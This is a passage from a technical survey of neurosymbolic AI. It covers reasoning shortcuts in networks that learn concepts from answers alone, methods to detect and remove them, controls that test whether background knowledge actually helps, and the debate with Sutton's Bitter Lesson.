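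Finally, a proof about the network doesn't cover the rest of the system. The ACAS Xu proofs assume that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly and that the software picks the right one of the 45 networks. They also concern one piece of advice at a time, so they don't show that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow the advice for a minute. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move, like the model of the car and the wind in the Vehicle example. The proof would then depend on that model, as a shield's guarantee does.

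## Checking that the network's concepts mean what the rules assume

The rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" protects people only if the network's "pedestrian" score responds to pedestrians. In ROAD-R, annotators had labelled every road user, so the network learned to match each score to what it names. Many neurosymbolic systems are trained only on final answers, without labels for the quantities in their rules. Such a system can get every answer right and satisfy every rule even if its "red light" score responds to pedestrians, so measuring its accuracy and rule violations would not reveal the mistake.

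### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a programming language that connects neural networks to logical rules. In a common test, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and must output their sum. For each image, a neural network assigns a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. These digits are the *concepts*, the intermediate quantities that the rules use. A fixed rule then adds them. Each training example contains two images and their sum, but no labels for the individual digits.

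Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, and the label is 8. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.5 for "3" and 0.5 for "2", and the second 0.8 for "5" and 0.2 for "6". Two of the possible pairs add up to 8, so the probability of the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Its gradient is −0.8 / 0.5 = −1.6 on "3" and −0.2 / 0.5 = −0.4 on "2", so training raises both scores but pushes "3" four times as strongly. Over many pairs, the network can learn to read unlabelled digits. DeepProbLog computes these sums with compiled circuits, as the semantic loss does.

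*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually train such systems on answers alone because concept labels are expensive to collect. Logic Tensor Networks and networks trained with the semantic loss can also learn concepts from answers alone.

### A network that swaps 0 and 1

In a simpler task, each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the label indicates whether the digits differ. A single network reads each image separately. Suppose it has learned to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

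| True digits | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | 1, 1 | same |
| 0, 1 | different | 1, 0 | different |
| 1, 0 | different | 0, 1 | different |
| 1, 1 | same | 0, 0 | same |

The network gets every answer right while misidentifying every concept. Its loss is as low as that of a network that identifies the concepts correctly, so training does not favor either one.

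To define this failure, let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts that the network predicts for them, and β the function that derives the answer from the concepts. The network has taken a *reasoning shortcut* if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some possible g

A network that reads one image at a time can treat the two digits in four ways. It can read them correctly, swap them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The last two always give the answer "same", so the training labels rule them out. A single image labelled "0" then rules out the swap.

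A network that processes both images together has more possible mappings, because it can map each of the two "same" pairs to either "same" pair, and each of the two "different" pairs to either "different" pair. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. Labelling both digits in one pair fixes the mapping of that pair only, and leaves seven shortcuts.

### Counting shortcuts

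*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for this count. The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that the network can learn and that give the right answer for every combination of concepts in the training data, minus 1 for the correct reading. The formula counts only readings that give each combination of concepts one definite interpretation. If at least two such readings fit the data, uncertain mixtures of them also fit.

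If the network can learn any function and the training data contain every combination of concepts, each answer that M combinations can produce multiplies the number of readings that fit by Mᴹ. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Three of the four combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 readings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. When the task is to add two digits, ten pairs add up to 9, so this sum alone multiplies the number by 10¹⁰, or ten billion. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads every pair with a sum of 10 as 8 and 2.

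The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training loss and the network's architecture. Replacing DeepProbLog with another method does not change the count, because all these methods derive the same answer once the concepts are certain.

If the count is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives three conditions for this result. Each image must determine its concepts, the concepts must determine the answer, and the method must not score an uncertain mixture of concepts as highly as a definite reading when the two lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets the last condition.

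A positive count shows only that shortcuts are possible. To measure how often networks learn them, Marconato and colleagues trained networks until each method had produced 30 that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On digit sums, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of those trained with the semantic loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. On the task of deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, every network had learned one.

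### Why more data and true rules may not help

Those training sets already contained every combination of concepts, so more examples of the same kind could not have removed the shortcuts. The same is true of the two-image task, because all four of its combinations are consistent with the swap.

Training data that omit some pairs of digits allow even more misreadings. Suppose the only training pairs are 4 and 5, with a sum of 9, and 3 and 2, with a sum of 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. It would still get them right on a million more photographs of these pairs. Adding one example of 4 and 2, with a sum of 6, would rule out this misreading, because the network would answer 7.

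Complete data can be enough to identify the digits when the same network reads each image separately. Two images of the same digit c add up to 2c, which is different for every digit, so these pairs identify all ten digits. In the two-image task, two 0s and two 1s both give "same". Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth proved in 2023 that a low error on the answers guarantees a low error on the concepts in the first case but not in the second. For pairs, their bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of the answer error, so cutting the answer error to a hundredth lowers the bound only tenfold.

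Making the rules more accurate may not help either. The rule about pedestrians and red lights is already true, but it treats the two alike, so a network can confuse them without giving a wrong answer. The rules also have to distinguish the concepts. A rule that cars may turn right at a red light if nobody is crossing would distinguish them, provided the training labels record when turning right was allowed.

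### What wrong concepts do on new tasks

A shortcut does no harm as long as people need only the answers and the task stays the same. Suppose developers reuse the network that swaps 0 and 1 to decide whether both images show a 1. It wrongly answers "yes" for two 0s and "no" for two 1s, so if the four possible pairs are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a car's network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car stops correctly for both. Developers then install the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would drive on even when people are in the road. Even in the original car, the system would falsely report a red light as the reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

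A system can predict answers much more accurately than the concepts it derives them from. In BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from real driving videos, the system predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts and uses rules to derive whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. DeepProbLog guaranteed that the outputs obeyed the rules, but its F1 score was 71.4 for the actions and only 39.4 for the concepts.

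Shortcuts explain only part of that shortfall. When Marconato and colleagues trained the network directly on concept labels, its concept score was only 60.3. About 20 points of the shortfall therefore come from learning without concept labels, and the rest probably comes from difficult images and faulty annotations.

The gap was wider on digits. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The networks processed each image separately, but the missing pairs allowed them to confuse even and odd digits. With the semantic loss, the F1 score was 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10 on the digits, so the network had learned to match images to digits consistently but wrongly. It would fail on almost any other task that uses the digits.

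Shortcuts also affect proofs. In neurosymbolic verification, if the network that defines "stop sign" learned the concept through a shortcut, the verifier proves a statement about something other than stop signs.

### Checking whether the rules allow another reading

Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a network. rsbench, a benchmark suite that Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, provides arithmetic, visual-logic and driving tasks that are prone to shortcuts, and a program that counts the shortcuts. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, the program lists every possible combination of true concepts and passes the problem to a satisfiability solver. Listing them all is practical for five digits with five possible values each (3,125 combinations), but impractical for the Kandinsky task, which has 18 concepts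 with three possible values each (about 387 million combinations).

The same 2026 paper instead checks whether the rules allow only one reading of the concepts. Given the rules and the intended reading, a logic program searches for another reading that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of this kind. Otherwise, a repair program adds a constraint that fixes the meaning of one concept on which the two readings disagree, and the search starts again.

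In MNIST-Half, the digits run from 0 to 4, and the training data contain four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix 0 and 1, but the search finds that a network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get all four sums right. The table's third column excludes readings that give two different digits the same name.

| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with distinct names | Constraints added to remove all shortcuts |
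|---|---|---|---|
| Do two images differ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | not meaningful | 21 |

Each search took about half a second or less, although no known method is fast in the worst case. For the digit tasks, one or two added facts were enough. For BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix all 21 concepts, which amounts to labelling every one. The repair failed on SDD-OIA, a similar driving task. The driving results are based on two to eight artificial examples rather than the full data sets, which would impose more constraints and might leave far fewer shortcuts.

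A quicker check would be to test whether any two values can be swapped without breaking a rule, but this can miss shortcuts. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each digit is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the network could read the images as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 and still satisfy every rule.

When shortcuts remain, well-chosen labels can remove several at once. Suppose four images each show a different digit from 0 to 3, and the rules state that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight readings fit this description. Labelling the first image "0" makes the last one 3 and leaves two readings, and labelling either middle image rules out one of those. In harder cases, developers may have to label every concept on which the readings disagree.

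The paper also studies which renamings of values preserve all the solutions, treating the values of all concepts as one shared list. Xin Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that four of the benchmarks don't fit this definition. In one, CLE4EVR, colour, shape, material and size each have their own list of values. Merging these lists leaves 90.91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained by any renaming, compared with 0% when they stay separate. Requiring distinct names also makes no sense for 21 concepts that can each only be "yes" or "no".

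### Finding shortcuts in a trained network

Developers can detect a shortcut in a trained network by labelling the concepts in some test images and comparing the labels with the network's predictions. A table of true against predicted concepts shows which ones the network confuses. If it consistently swaps one concept for another, a handful of labelled images is enough to reveal the error.

Occasional misreadings are harder to find, but Xu shows where to look. He trained networks on the arithmetic tasks in rsbench, with ten runs per task, and found 94 cases in which a network misread a digit but still got the answer right. All 94 were multiplications whose product was 0. If one digit is a 0, the network can misread the other as anything without changing the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors involved 7 instead.

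These cases came from 40,000 evaluations, so the networks were mostly sound. Independent misreadings would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run. Xu observed 9.4, which suggests that about two thirds were ordinary mistakes that happened to leave the answer unchanged. Testers with few labels should therefore start with answers that many combinations can produce, such as a product of 0 or the action "stop".

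### Remedies that need few or no concept labels

The easiest remedy is architectural independence, which means predicting each concept only from the part of the input that shows it. For digits, the same network reads each image separately. In Marconato and colleagues' tests with complete data, this lowered the share of networks with shortcuts to zero for all three methods, from between 82.9% and 100%.

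That result covers the three-bit task, where swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns an odd number of 1s into an even number and so changes the answer. With two images, the swap leaves the answer unchanged, as shown above. The networks that failed on MNIST-EvenOdd also read their images separately, so separate reading is not enough when some combinations are missing from the training data. It is also harder to read objects separately in street scenes, where pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same picture.

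Training on several tasks at once works when the tasks distinguish different concepts. If two digits have a sum of 8 and a product of 15, they must be 3 and 5, in either order. Marconato and colleagues tested this on three pairs of digits. Networks trained only on sums had a concept F1 score of 0.0 with all three methods. Those trained only on products scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those trained on both scored between 98.3 and 99.8. This approach requires a second set of rules and answers for the same inputs, which may not exist outside arithmetic.

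Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the input from the predicted concepts and some information about style. If the first network labels both 2 and 3 as "2", the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. But consistently swapping 0 and 1 loses no information, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a "1". For a network that processes two images together, each showing a 0 or a 1, perfect reconstruction would reduce the 15 shortcuts to three, including the swap.

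The table shows concept F1 scores on MNIST-EvenOdd. The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all concept values equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
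| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy solved the problem for any method. The concept labels presumably covered only some of the digits, since complete labels would have taught the network to read them all. Reconstruction also lowered the F1 score for the sums from 98.1 to 76.3 with Logic Tensor Networks and from 85.1 to 79.8 with DeepProbLog. The best combination of remedies depended on the method, so developers have to test them on their own system.

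On the driving task, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. The entropy penalty alone, which needs no labels, raised the concept score to 48.1 and the action score slightly, to 72.1. A developer who picked the version with the highest action score would therefore get worse concepts than the version trained with labels learned.

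*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes another remedy that doesn't need concept labels. It uses a formal description of the field to make some combinations of concepts more likely than others during training. The method can separate two concepts only if the description treats them differently.

### Rules that name the concepts

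In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue used MNIST-Half to test whether more rules remove shortcuts. They first added the sum 0 + 2 = 2, then 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table gives the share of digits read correctly. It includes NeurASP, another system that connects networks to logic programs, with two versions of the rules, one that uses ordinary arithmetic and one that names the digits in each training pair.

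| Sums in training | Takemura and Inoue | NeurASP, arithmetic | NeurASP, named digits | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1% | 41.0% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| With 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 41.1% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the MNIST test images of the digits 0 to 4 show a 0 or a 1. The first row is therefore what we would expect if the networks classified 0 and 1 correctly and used a shortcut for all the other digits.

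Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the reading of 2, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4, so the arithmetic leaves no shortcuts. NeurASP with arithmetic rules still stayed at 41.1%. Having no shortcuts guarantees correct concepts only if training reaches a perfect fit, and here it evidently did not.

With named digits, NeurASP reached 97.4% on the same sums. Takemura and Inoue's rules also name the digits. For a sum of 5, the rules require the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, although 1 and 4 also add up to 5. Such a rule works much like a concept label, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than the method. Taken literally, these rules would exclude both shortcuts even with the original four sums, so the 41.1% in the first row remains unexplained.

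DeepProbLog's result is also suspect. A network that had taken either shortcut would still read 0 and 1 correctly and score about 41%. The actual score of 0.2% suggests training failed or the setup contained an error, especially as DeepProbLog did well on two-digit sums in the tests by Konathala and colleagues.

Takemura and Inoue also tested vacuous satisfaction, using the task with no labelled sixes. Their method recognised 92.3% of the sixes in MNIST but only 42.4% in USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. All these tests used digits, and Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real scenes.

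### Ensembles that reveal uncertain concepts

If two readings of the concepts fit the data equally well, a system can at least show that it is uncertain between them. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several networks and rewards them for fitting the answers with different concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the goal as assigning equal probability to all readings that fit the data equally well.

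In the two-image task, an ensemble might contain one correct network and one that swaps the digits. For images of 0 and 1, the first network outputs "0, 1" and the second outputs "1, 0". The ensemble then gives each digit a probability of 0.5 for each image, so users can see that they shouldn't rely on the individual labels, but the two digits differ in both networks' outputs.

The system must average whole readings to keep this agreement. If it averaged the digits separately and treated them as independent, the probability that they differ would fall to 0.5, and the system would lose the correct answer. For the same reason, a single network that predicts its concepts independently cannot represent this uncertainty without making its answers worse.

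An ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Developers can label the images on which the networks disagree most, since the ensemble alone doesn't determine which reading is right. If all the networks learn the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong concept, so agreement doesn't prove that a concept is correct.

### Concept labels from pretrained models

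Large models trained on images and text already connect words such as "pedestrian" with pictures, so they could supply concept labels cheaply. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that researchers have derived bounds on the risk of shortcuts for networks whose concept reader was pretrained. These bounds do not show that a particular model recognises a particular concept.

The labels don't have to be perfect to rule out a swap. If a pretrained model labels 0s and 1s correctly 90% of the time, a correct reader matches 90% of its labels and a swapped reader only 10%, so training favors the correct one. Consistent errors are more harmful. If the pretrained model labels every cyclist as a pedestrian, the new network will learn to do the same.

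In the driving experiment, annotators had consistently mislabeled the concepts needed for a left turn, marking them as absent in many BDD-OIA images where they were present. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict these concepts as absent, even when trained with concept labels. Consistent errors in labels from a pretrained model could have the same effect.

Before training on a pretrained model's labels, developers should therefore check the labels for each concept against human labels. The images for this check should include enough pedestrians, because a model that always outputs "no pedestrian" would pass easily on empty roads.

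## Measuring whether the knowledge helped

The rules may have added nothing to a network's accuracy, even if the network satisfies them, passes its tests and identifies its concepts correctly. To credit a gain to background knowledge, researchers have to rule out other explanations, each with its own comparison.

| Compare with | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same network without the rules | The network was already good enough |
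| A stronger network without the rules | A better architecture would gain as much |
| The rules applied only at inference | Training with the rules was unnecessary |
| More labelled examples for the same money | The experts' time was better spent on labelling |
| Scrambled or irrelevant knowledge | Any added structure or noise would help |

All versions should also get the same amount of tuning. On ROAD-R, the best of nine constrained versions of each detector was compared with a single unconstrained version, which would favour the constrained detectors even if the rules had no effect. The second comparison is also easy to get wrong, for example by using a weak standard solver, as in the cases McGreivy and Hakim's review describes.

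The fourth comparison is clearer when the value of the rules is expressed as the amount of extra labelled data that would give the same improvement. In Stoian and colleagues' driving experiment, a detector trained with Gödel logic and 20% of the labels reached an f-mAP of 30.76. Without rules, it reached 26.81 with 20% of the labels and 31.56 with 50%. Linear interpolation between these two scores gives 30.76 at about 45% of the labels, so the rules were worth about as much as labels for another 25% of the data. Annotating that much data probably costs more than writing 243 short rules. With 10% of the labels, the same calculation gives only another 8%. With all the labels, Gödel logic lowered the f-mAP, so the rules had no value by this measure.

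### Generating rules and data together

Real data sets come with fixed rules, so researchers can't vary the rules to see when they help. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* presents NeSySy, a program that generates both the rules and the data.

A typical task has ten numbers as input and 15 yes-or-no labels as output. NeSySy first picks a hidden combination of labels. It then generates random clauses that each join three labels with "or", such as "not label 2, or label 7, or not label 11", negating each label with probability one half. It discards any clause that the hidden combination breaks, so at least one output satisfies all the remaining clauses. The *clause-to-variable ratio* is the number of clauses divided by the number of labels. At a ratio of 2, there are 30 clauses. Each forbids an eighth of the 32,768 possible combinations, and together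 they leave several hundred.

NeSySy produces the data by training a network to give varied outputs and running it on random inputs. If an output breaks a rule, a solver repairs it by replacing it with the admissible output that differs in the fewest labels. NeSySy can instead filter out such outputs. With one size of generating network, an ordinary learner got 71% of outputs right on repaired data and 91% on filtered data, a larger difference than any method below achieved.

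The team compared four methods on repaired data, using 3,500 training examples per task:

- a plain network that scores each label separately
- the same network with a CCN+ layer, which clamps one score at a time
- the plain network with exact repair, in which a solver finds the nearest admissible output at inference
- a sequential model, which decides the labels one by one and never sees the rules

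Most of the experiments used 25 training runs per setting, five on each of five data sets. For this comparison, the team tried three network sizes, trained each from three random starts, and reported the best size for each method. This makes the comparison fairer because the plain network could also be larger. An output counts as correct only if all 15 labels are right. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the plain network, in percentage points, and the violation rates of the two methods that can break rules.

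| Ratio | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential | Violations, plain | Violations, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | +0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The standard errors range from 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the effect of CCN+ could be zero at every ratio. The sequential model gained about twice as much as exact repair, although only exact repair used the rules.

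All the data here obey the rules, so every output that breaks a rule is wrong. Exact repair changes only those outputs, so its gain shows how often a repair produced the right answer. At a ratio of 2, exact repair corrected about 3.9 of the 10.5 points of violations, or 37%. The other repairs produced answers that obeyed the rules but were still wrong. The sequential model can also correct wrong answers that break no rule.

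The gains mostly shrank as the training set grew. These figures are for a ratio of 2.

| Training examples | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | +0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The team suggests that shortcuts may explain the losses with CCN+. The clamping itself can't be the cause, because at a threshold of 0.5 it changes only outputs that break a rule, and those were already wrong. The loss of 1.3 points is about twice its standard error. If it is real, it must come from training through the layer.

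When the outputs were numbers instead of labels, exact repair lowered the average error by 3% to 5%. DRL, the clamping layer for inequalities joined by "or", raised the average error by 38% at a ratio of 2. At higher ratios, its rules took too long to compile.

### Where DeepProbLog helped

The team also tested learning from answers alone, using training data that showed only whether the hidden labels satisfied a formula. DeepProbLog received the formula and had to learn the labels, while a plain network of the same design predicted the answer directly.

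DeepProbLog did better than the plain network at intermediate ratios, where the formula is informative and neither nearly always true nor nearly always false. At low and high ratios, the two did about equally well. With a more complicated data-generating process, the plain network got worse and DeepProbLog hardly changed. Adding layers to both narrowed the gap until they were comparable, so the formula mainly made up for a small network.

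*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* lists several limits. The team tested no rule losses and only one system that learns from answers alone, DeepProbLog. The team also kept most settings fixed instead of tuning them for each method, and has no theory to explain the trends. NeSySy can't generate rules that relate several inputs, which fairness and time series often require.

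Other features of the study also affect how far its results carry over. The sequential model is the team's own, and the labels came from a network followed by the nearest admissible repair. The exact-repair method produces its answers the same way, so the data may suit it unusually well. Random clauses also have no meaning, whereas an expert's rule may describe cases that the training data lack.

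### Replacing true facts with random ones

NeSySy's comparisons don't include a control with scrambled knowledge. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this control in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, on language models that receive facts along with a text. These systems recognise a name in the text, look it up in a *knowledge graph* (a large collection of facts about named things) and feed the matching facts to the model. Fu and colleagues replaced the matching facts with random ones in both training and testing, and kept everything else the same. In a further test, they supplied random numbers.

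| Knowledge supplied | ERNIE, naming types of things | LUKE, answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 90.9 |
| Matching facts | 75.3 | 92.3 |
| Random facts | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| Random numbers | 75.1 | 92.3 |

The figures are F1 scores. In the first comparison in the list, both systems scored at least 1.4 points higher with knowledge than without it. But random facts gave the same gains, so the content of the facts can't explain them. Results were similar for three other systems, across 12 data sets in all. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treat the facts as noise, which helps in the same way as slightly altering training examples. The scores without knowledge come from earlier papers, so differences in training could also account for part of the gain.

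They then supplied simpler knowledge. For a text about Grumpy Cat, they told the model only that Grumpy Cat is a cat and that a cat is an animal. On FewRel, a test of recognising relations between named things, the model scored 87.3 with matching facts, 83.4 with random facts and 84.9 with no facts, so the content did matter here. On a second relation test, matching facts beat random ones by 5.5 points, but the scores with random facts varied by almost 9 points between runs. Most of these experiments used models from around 2019. In a small test with ChatGPT, adding facts raised accuracy from 88% to 92%, but the test did not include random facts for comparison.

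*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in networks that predict disease from gene activity. In these networks, a gene is connected to a unit only if it belongs to the biological pathway that the unit represents. Caranzano and colleagues shuffled which genes belonged to which pathways but kept the number of connections the same. In all 15 models they analysed, the shuffled version did at least as well as the original, and in three it did significantly better. To check that they hadn't picked a lucky shuffle, they repeated the test with 30 shuffles on five of the models. They conclude that removing connections helps, whichever ones are removed. The pathway databases are incomplete and ignore how pathways change during disease, so the result may reflect flaws in the databases more than the biology.

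Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, tested systems that use knowledge graphs to recommend films, books or music. They measured the contribution of the graph as

(accuracy with the graph − accuracy with the damaged graph) / (share damaged × accuracy with the graph)

If accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.19 when half of the facts are made false, the relative drop in accuracy divided by the fraction of facts falsified is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.1. Across four data sets, this value was positive or negative depending on the system and the data. Falsifying or deleting facts did not reliably lower accuracy even for new users, for whom the graph was supposed to matter most.

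Scrambling needs more care with rules than with facts. Shuffling the label names in ROAD-R could turn "no light is both red and green" into "no bus is in our lane". As a hard constraint, the shuffled rule would exclude correct outputs, so doing better than it would prove little. Shuffled rules are a fairer control when they are used in a loss, or when researchers keep only those that no training label breaks. Xu and colleagues used a control of this kind, a penalty on uncertainty, which achieved about nine tenths of the semantic loss's gain on MNIST with 100 labels.

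### When theory predicts a gain

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) works out when a rule loss and repair at inference should improve a classifier.

A rule loss helps by narrowing the choice of functions. The more functions a network could learn, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training examples by luck and fails on new ones. For a choice of N functions and m independent examples, a textbook bound says that, with 95% confidence, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most

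√((ln N + 3) / 2m)

With a million functions and 1,000 examples, the bound is 9.2 percentage points. A rule that excludes all but 1,000 of the functions lowers it to 7.0. With 100,000 examples, the same rule lowers the bound only from 0.9 to 0.7. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for infinite sets of functions. Both results fit the finding that rules help most when labels are scarce.

The cost is a bias towards functions that obey the rule. Let R be the error rate and V the average probability that a function gives to forbidden outputs. Let f₀ be the most accurate function the network can represent, and f the one with the lowest R + λV. Then

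R(f₀) ≤ R(f) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V_min)

where V_min is the lowest V that any available function achieves. If the most accurate function also has the lowest V, the bias is zero. Otherwise, even a true rule can reduce accuracy, because a small network may be able to satisfy it only by making other errors. More data doesn't remove this bias, so a rule loss that helps with few examples can do harm with many.

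Repair at inference lowers the scores of forbidden outputs or removes those outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that some amount of lowering improves the average cross-entropy if and only if the average probability the network gives to forbidden outputs exceeds the share of true answers that break the rule. Suppose 2% of true answers break the rule. A mild correction helps if the network gives forbidden outputs an average probability of 10%, but no correction helps if it gives them 1%. Removing forbidden outputs entirely would make the answer wrong in all of those 2% of cases.

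For a rule that is always true, removing the forbidden outputs lowers the cross-entropy by exactly the semantic loss, so the reduction is larger for a network that breaks the rule more. In the traffic-light example, removing them raised the probability of "red only" from 0.32 to 0.615. If the light is red, the cross-entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.49, and the difference is the semantic loss, −ln 0.52 = 0.65.

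A strong rule loss therefore reduces the benefit of repair, because it leaves few violations to correct. If the rule is sometimes false, repair may then do only harm. Training with the forbidden outputs already removed tends to leave more violations to correct, because it minimises the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss. This may be why removing CASPER after training left so many violations.

The theory covers tasks with one label per example, and its results on repair mostly concern cross-entropy, which can improve while the chosen answer stays the same. It also requires quantities that developers rarely know, such as V(f₀). In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) propose a simpler condition, which is that knowledge should agree with the data and add something the network can't easily learn from the data. They acknowledge that no general test for this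 exists. The rules in the NeSySy experiments didn't meet the second requirement, since the sequential model learned most of them from the labels.

### Built-in knowledge against more computation

If knowledge helps less as data and networks grow, building it in may not be worth the effort. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that this has happened repeatedly in AI. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if it were fixed and build in what they know. This helps at first, then progress levels off, and eventually a general method that uses more computation overtakes their approach. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words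 and the vocal tract. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but says that in practice working on one takes time away from the other.

Sutton's examples concern performance, however, and the methods that lost relied on advice about how to play games or recognize speech well. The winning chess program still contained the rules of chess, and it never made an illegal move. The computer vision example is less clear, because Sutton notes that modern networks keep convolution and some invariances, which are built-in knowledge about images, yet he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

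Defenders of built-in knowledge say that accuracy is only one goal. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, gives three other reasons to use it. Training with a rule loss takes fewer examples than relying on the data to reveal the rule. Some methods guarantee full compliance, which safety-critical uses require. Outsiders can read and correct knowledge written in a formal language. d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede to Sutton that rigid expert knowledge has held networks back, but point to the poor reliability and high data and energy use of purely data-driven systems.

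Recent results support Sutton on accuracy. The sequential model beat exact repair without being given any rules, a deeper network matched DeepProbLog, and shuffled pathways worked as well as real ones.

The claim about scarce data is only partly right. In the NeSySy experiments, exact repair gained most with 80 or 400 examples. The sequential model seems to have gained even more at those sizes, although its result with 80 examples is uncertain by more than 3 points. A developer with few labels therefore has reason to try a better architecture as well as rules.

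The evidence on compliance favours the defenders. At a ratio of 2, the sequential model still broke a rule in about one output in 90. More training might lower that rate, but only a check or a constraint layer can guarantee that no output breaks a rule. The two approaches are also easy to combine, because a solver can repair the few violations that a strong network leaves.

Knowledge is easier to audit when it is a list of rules, which anyone can read and check outputs against, than when it is built into a network's connections. Caranzano and colleagues counted how many of the 100 features ranked highest by one pathway network were known tumour-related genes. The count was 21 for the real network and 20 for a shuffled version, so the biological labels on the network's units did little to make its reasoning more informative.

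### Rules given in words

Developers can now state a rule in a prompt, which weakens Sutton's objection about wasted effort because it takes almost no time. But models don't always comply. GPT-4 sometimes failed to in the Ctrl-G test, as did the openly available models in Lee and colleagues' format experiments. Larger models may well do better, but a prompt is still a soft constraint and doesn't guarantee compliance.

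Two 2026 studies varied the facts given to language models. One of them, *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, kept the chain of facts that leads to each answer and replaced all the surrounding facts with unrelated ones. Across four models and 125 questions, the F1 score changed by only 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to 0.031). The models' use of evidence became slightly less faithful, which the answer score alone would not have shown.

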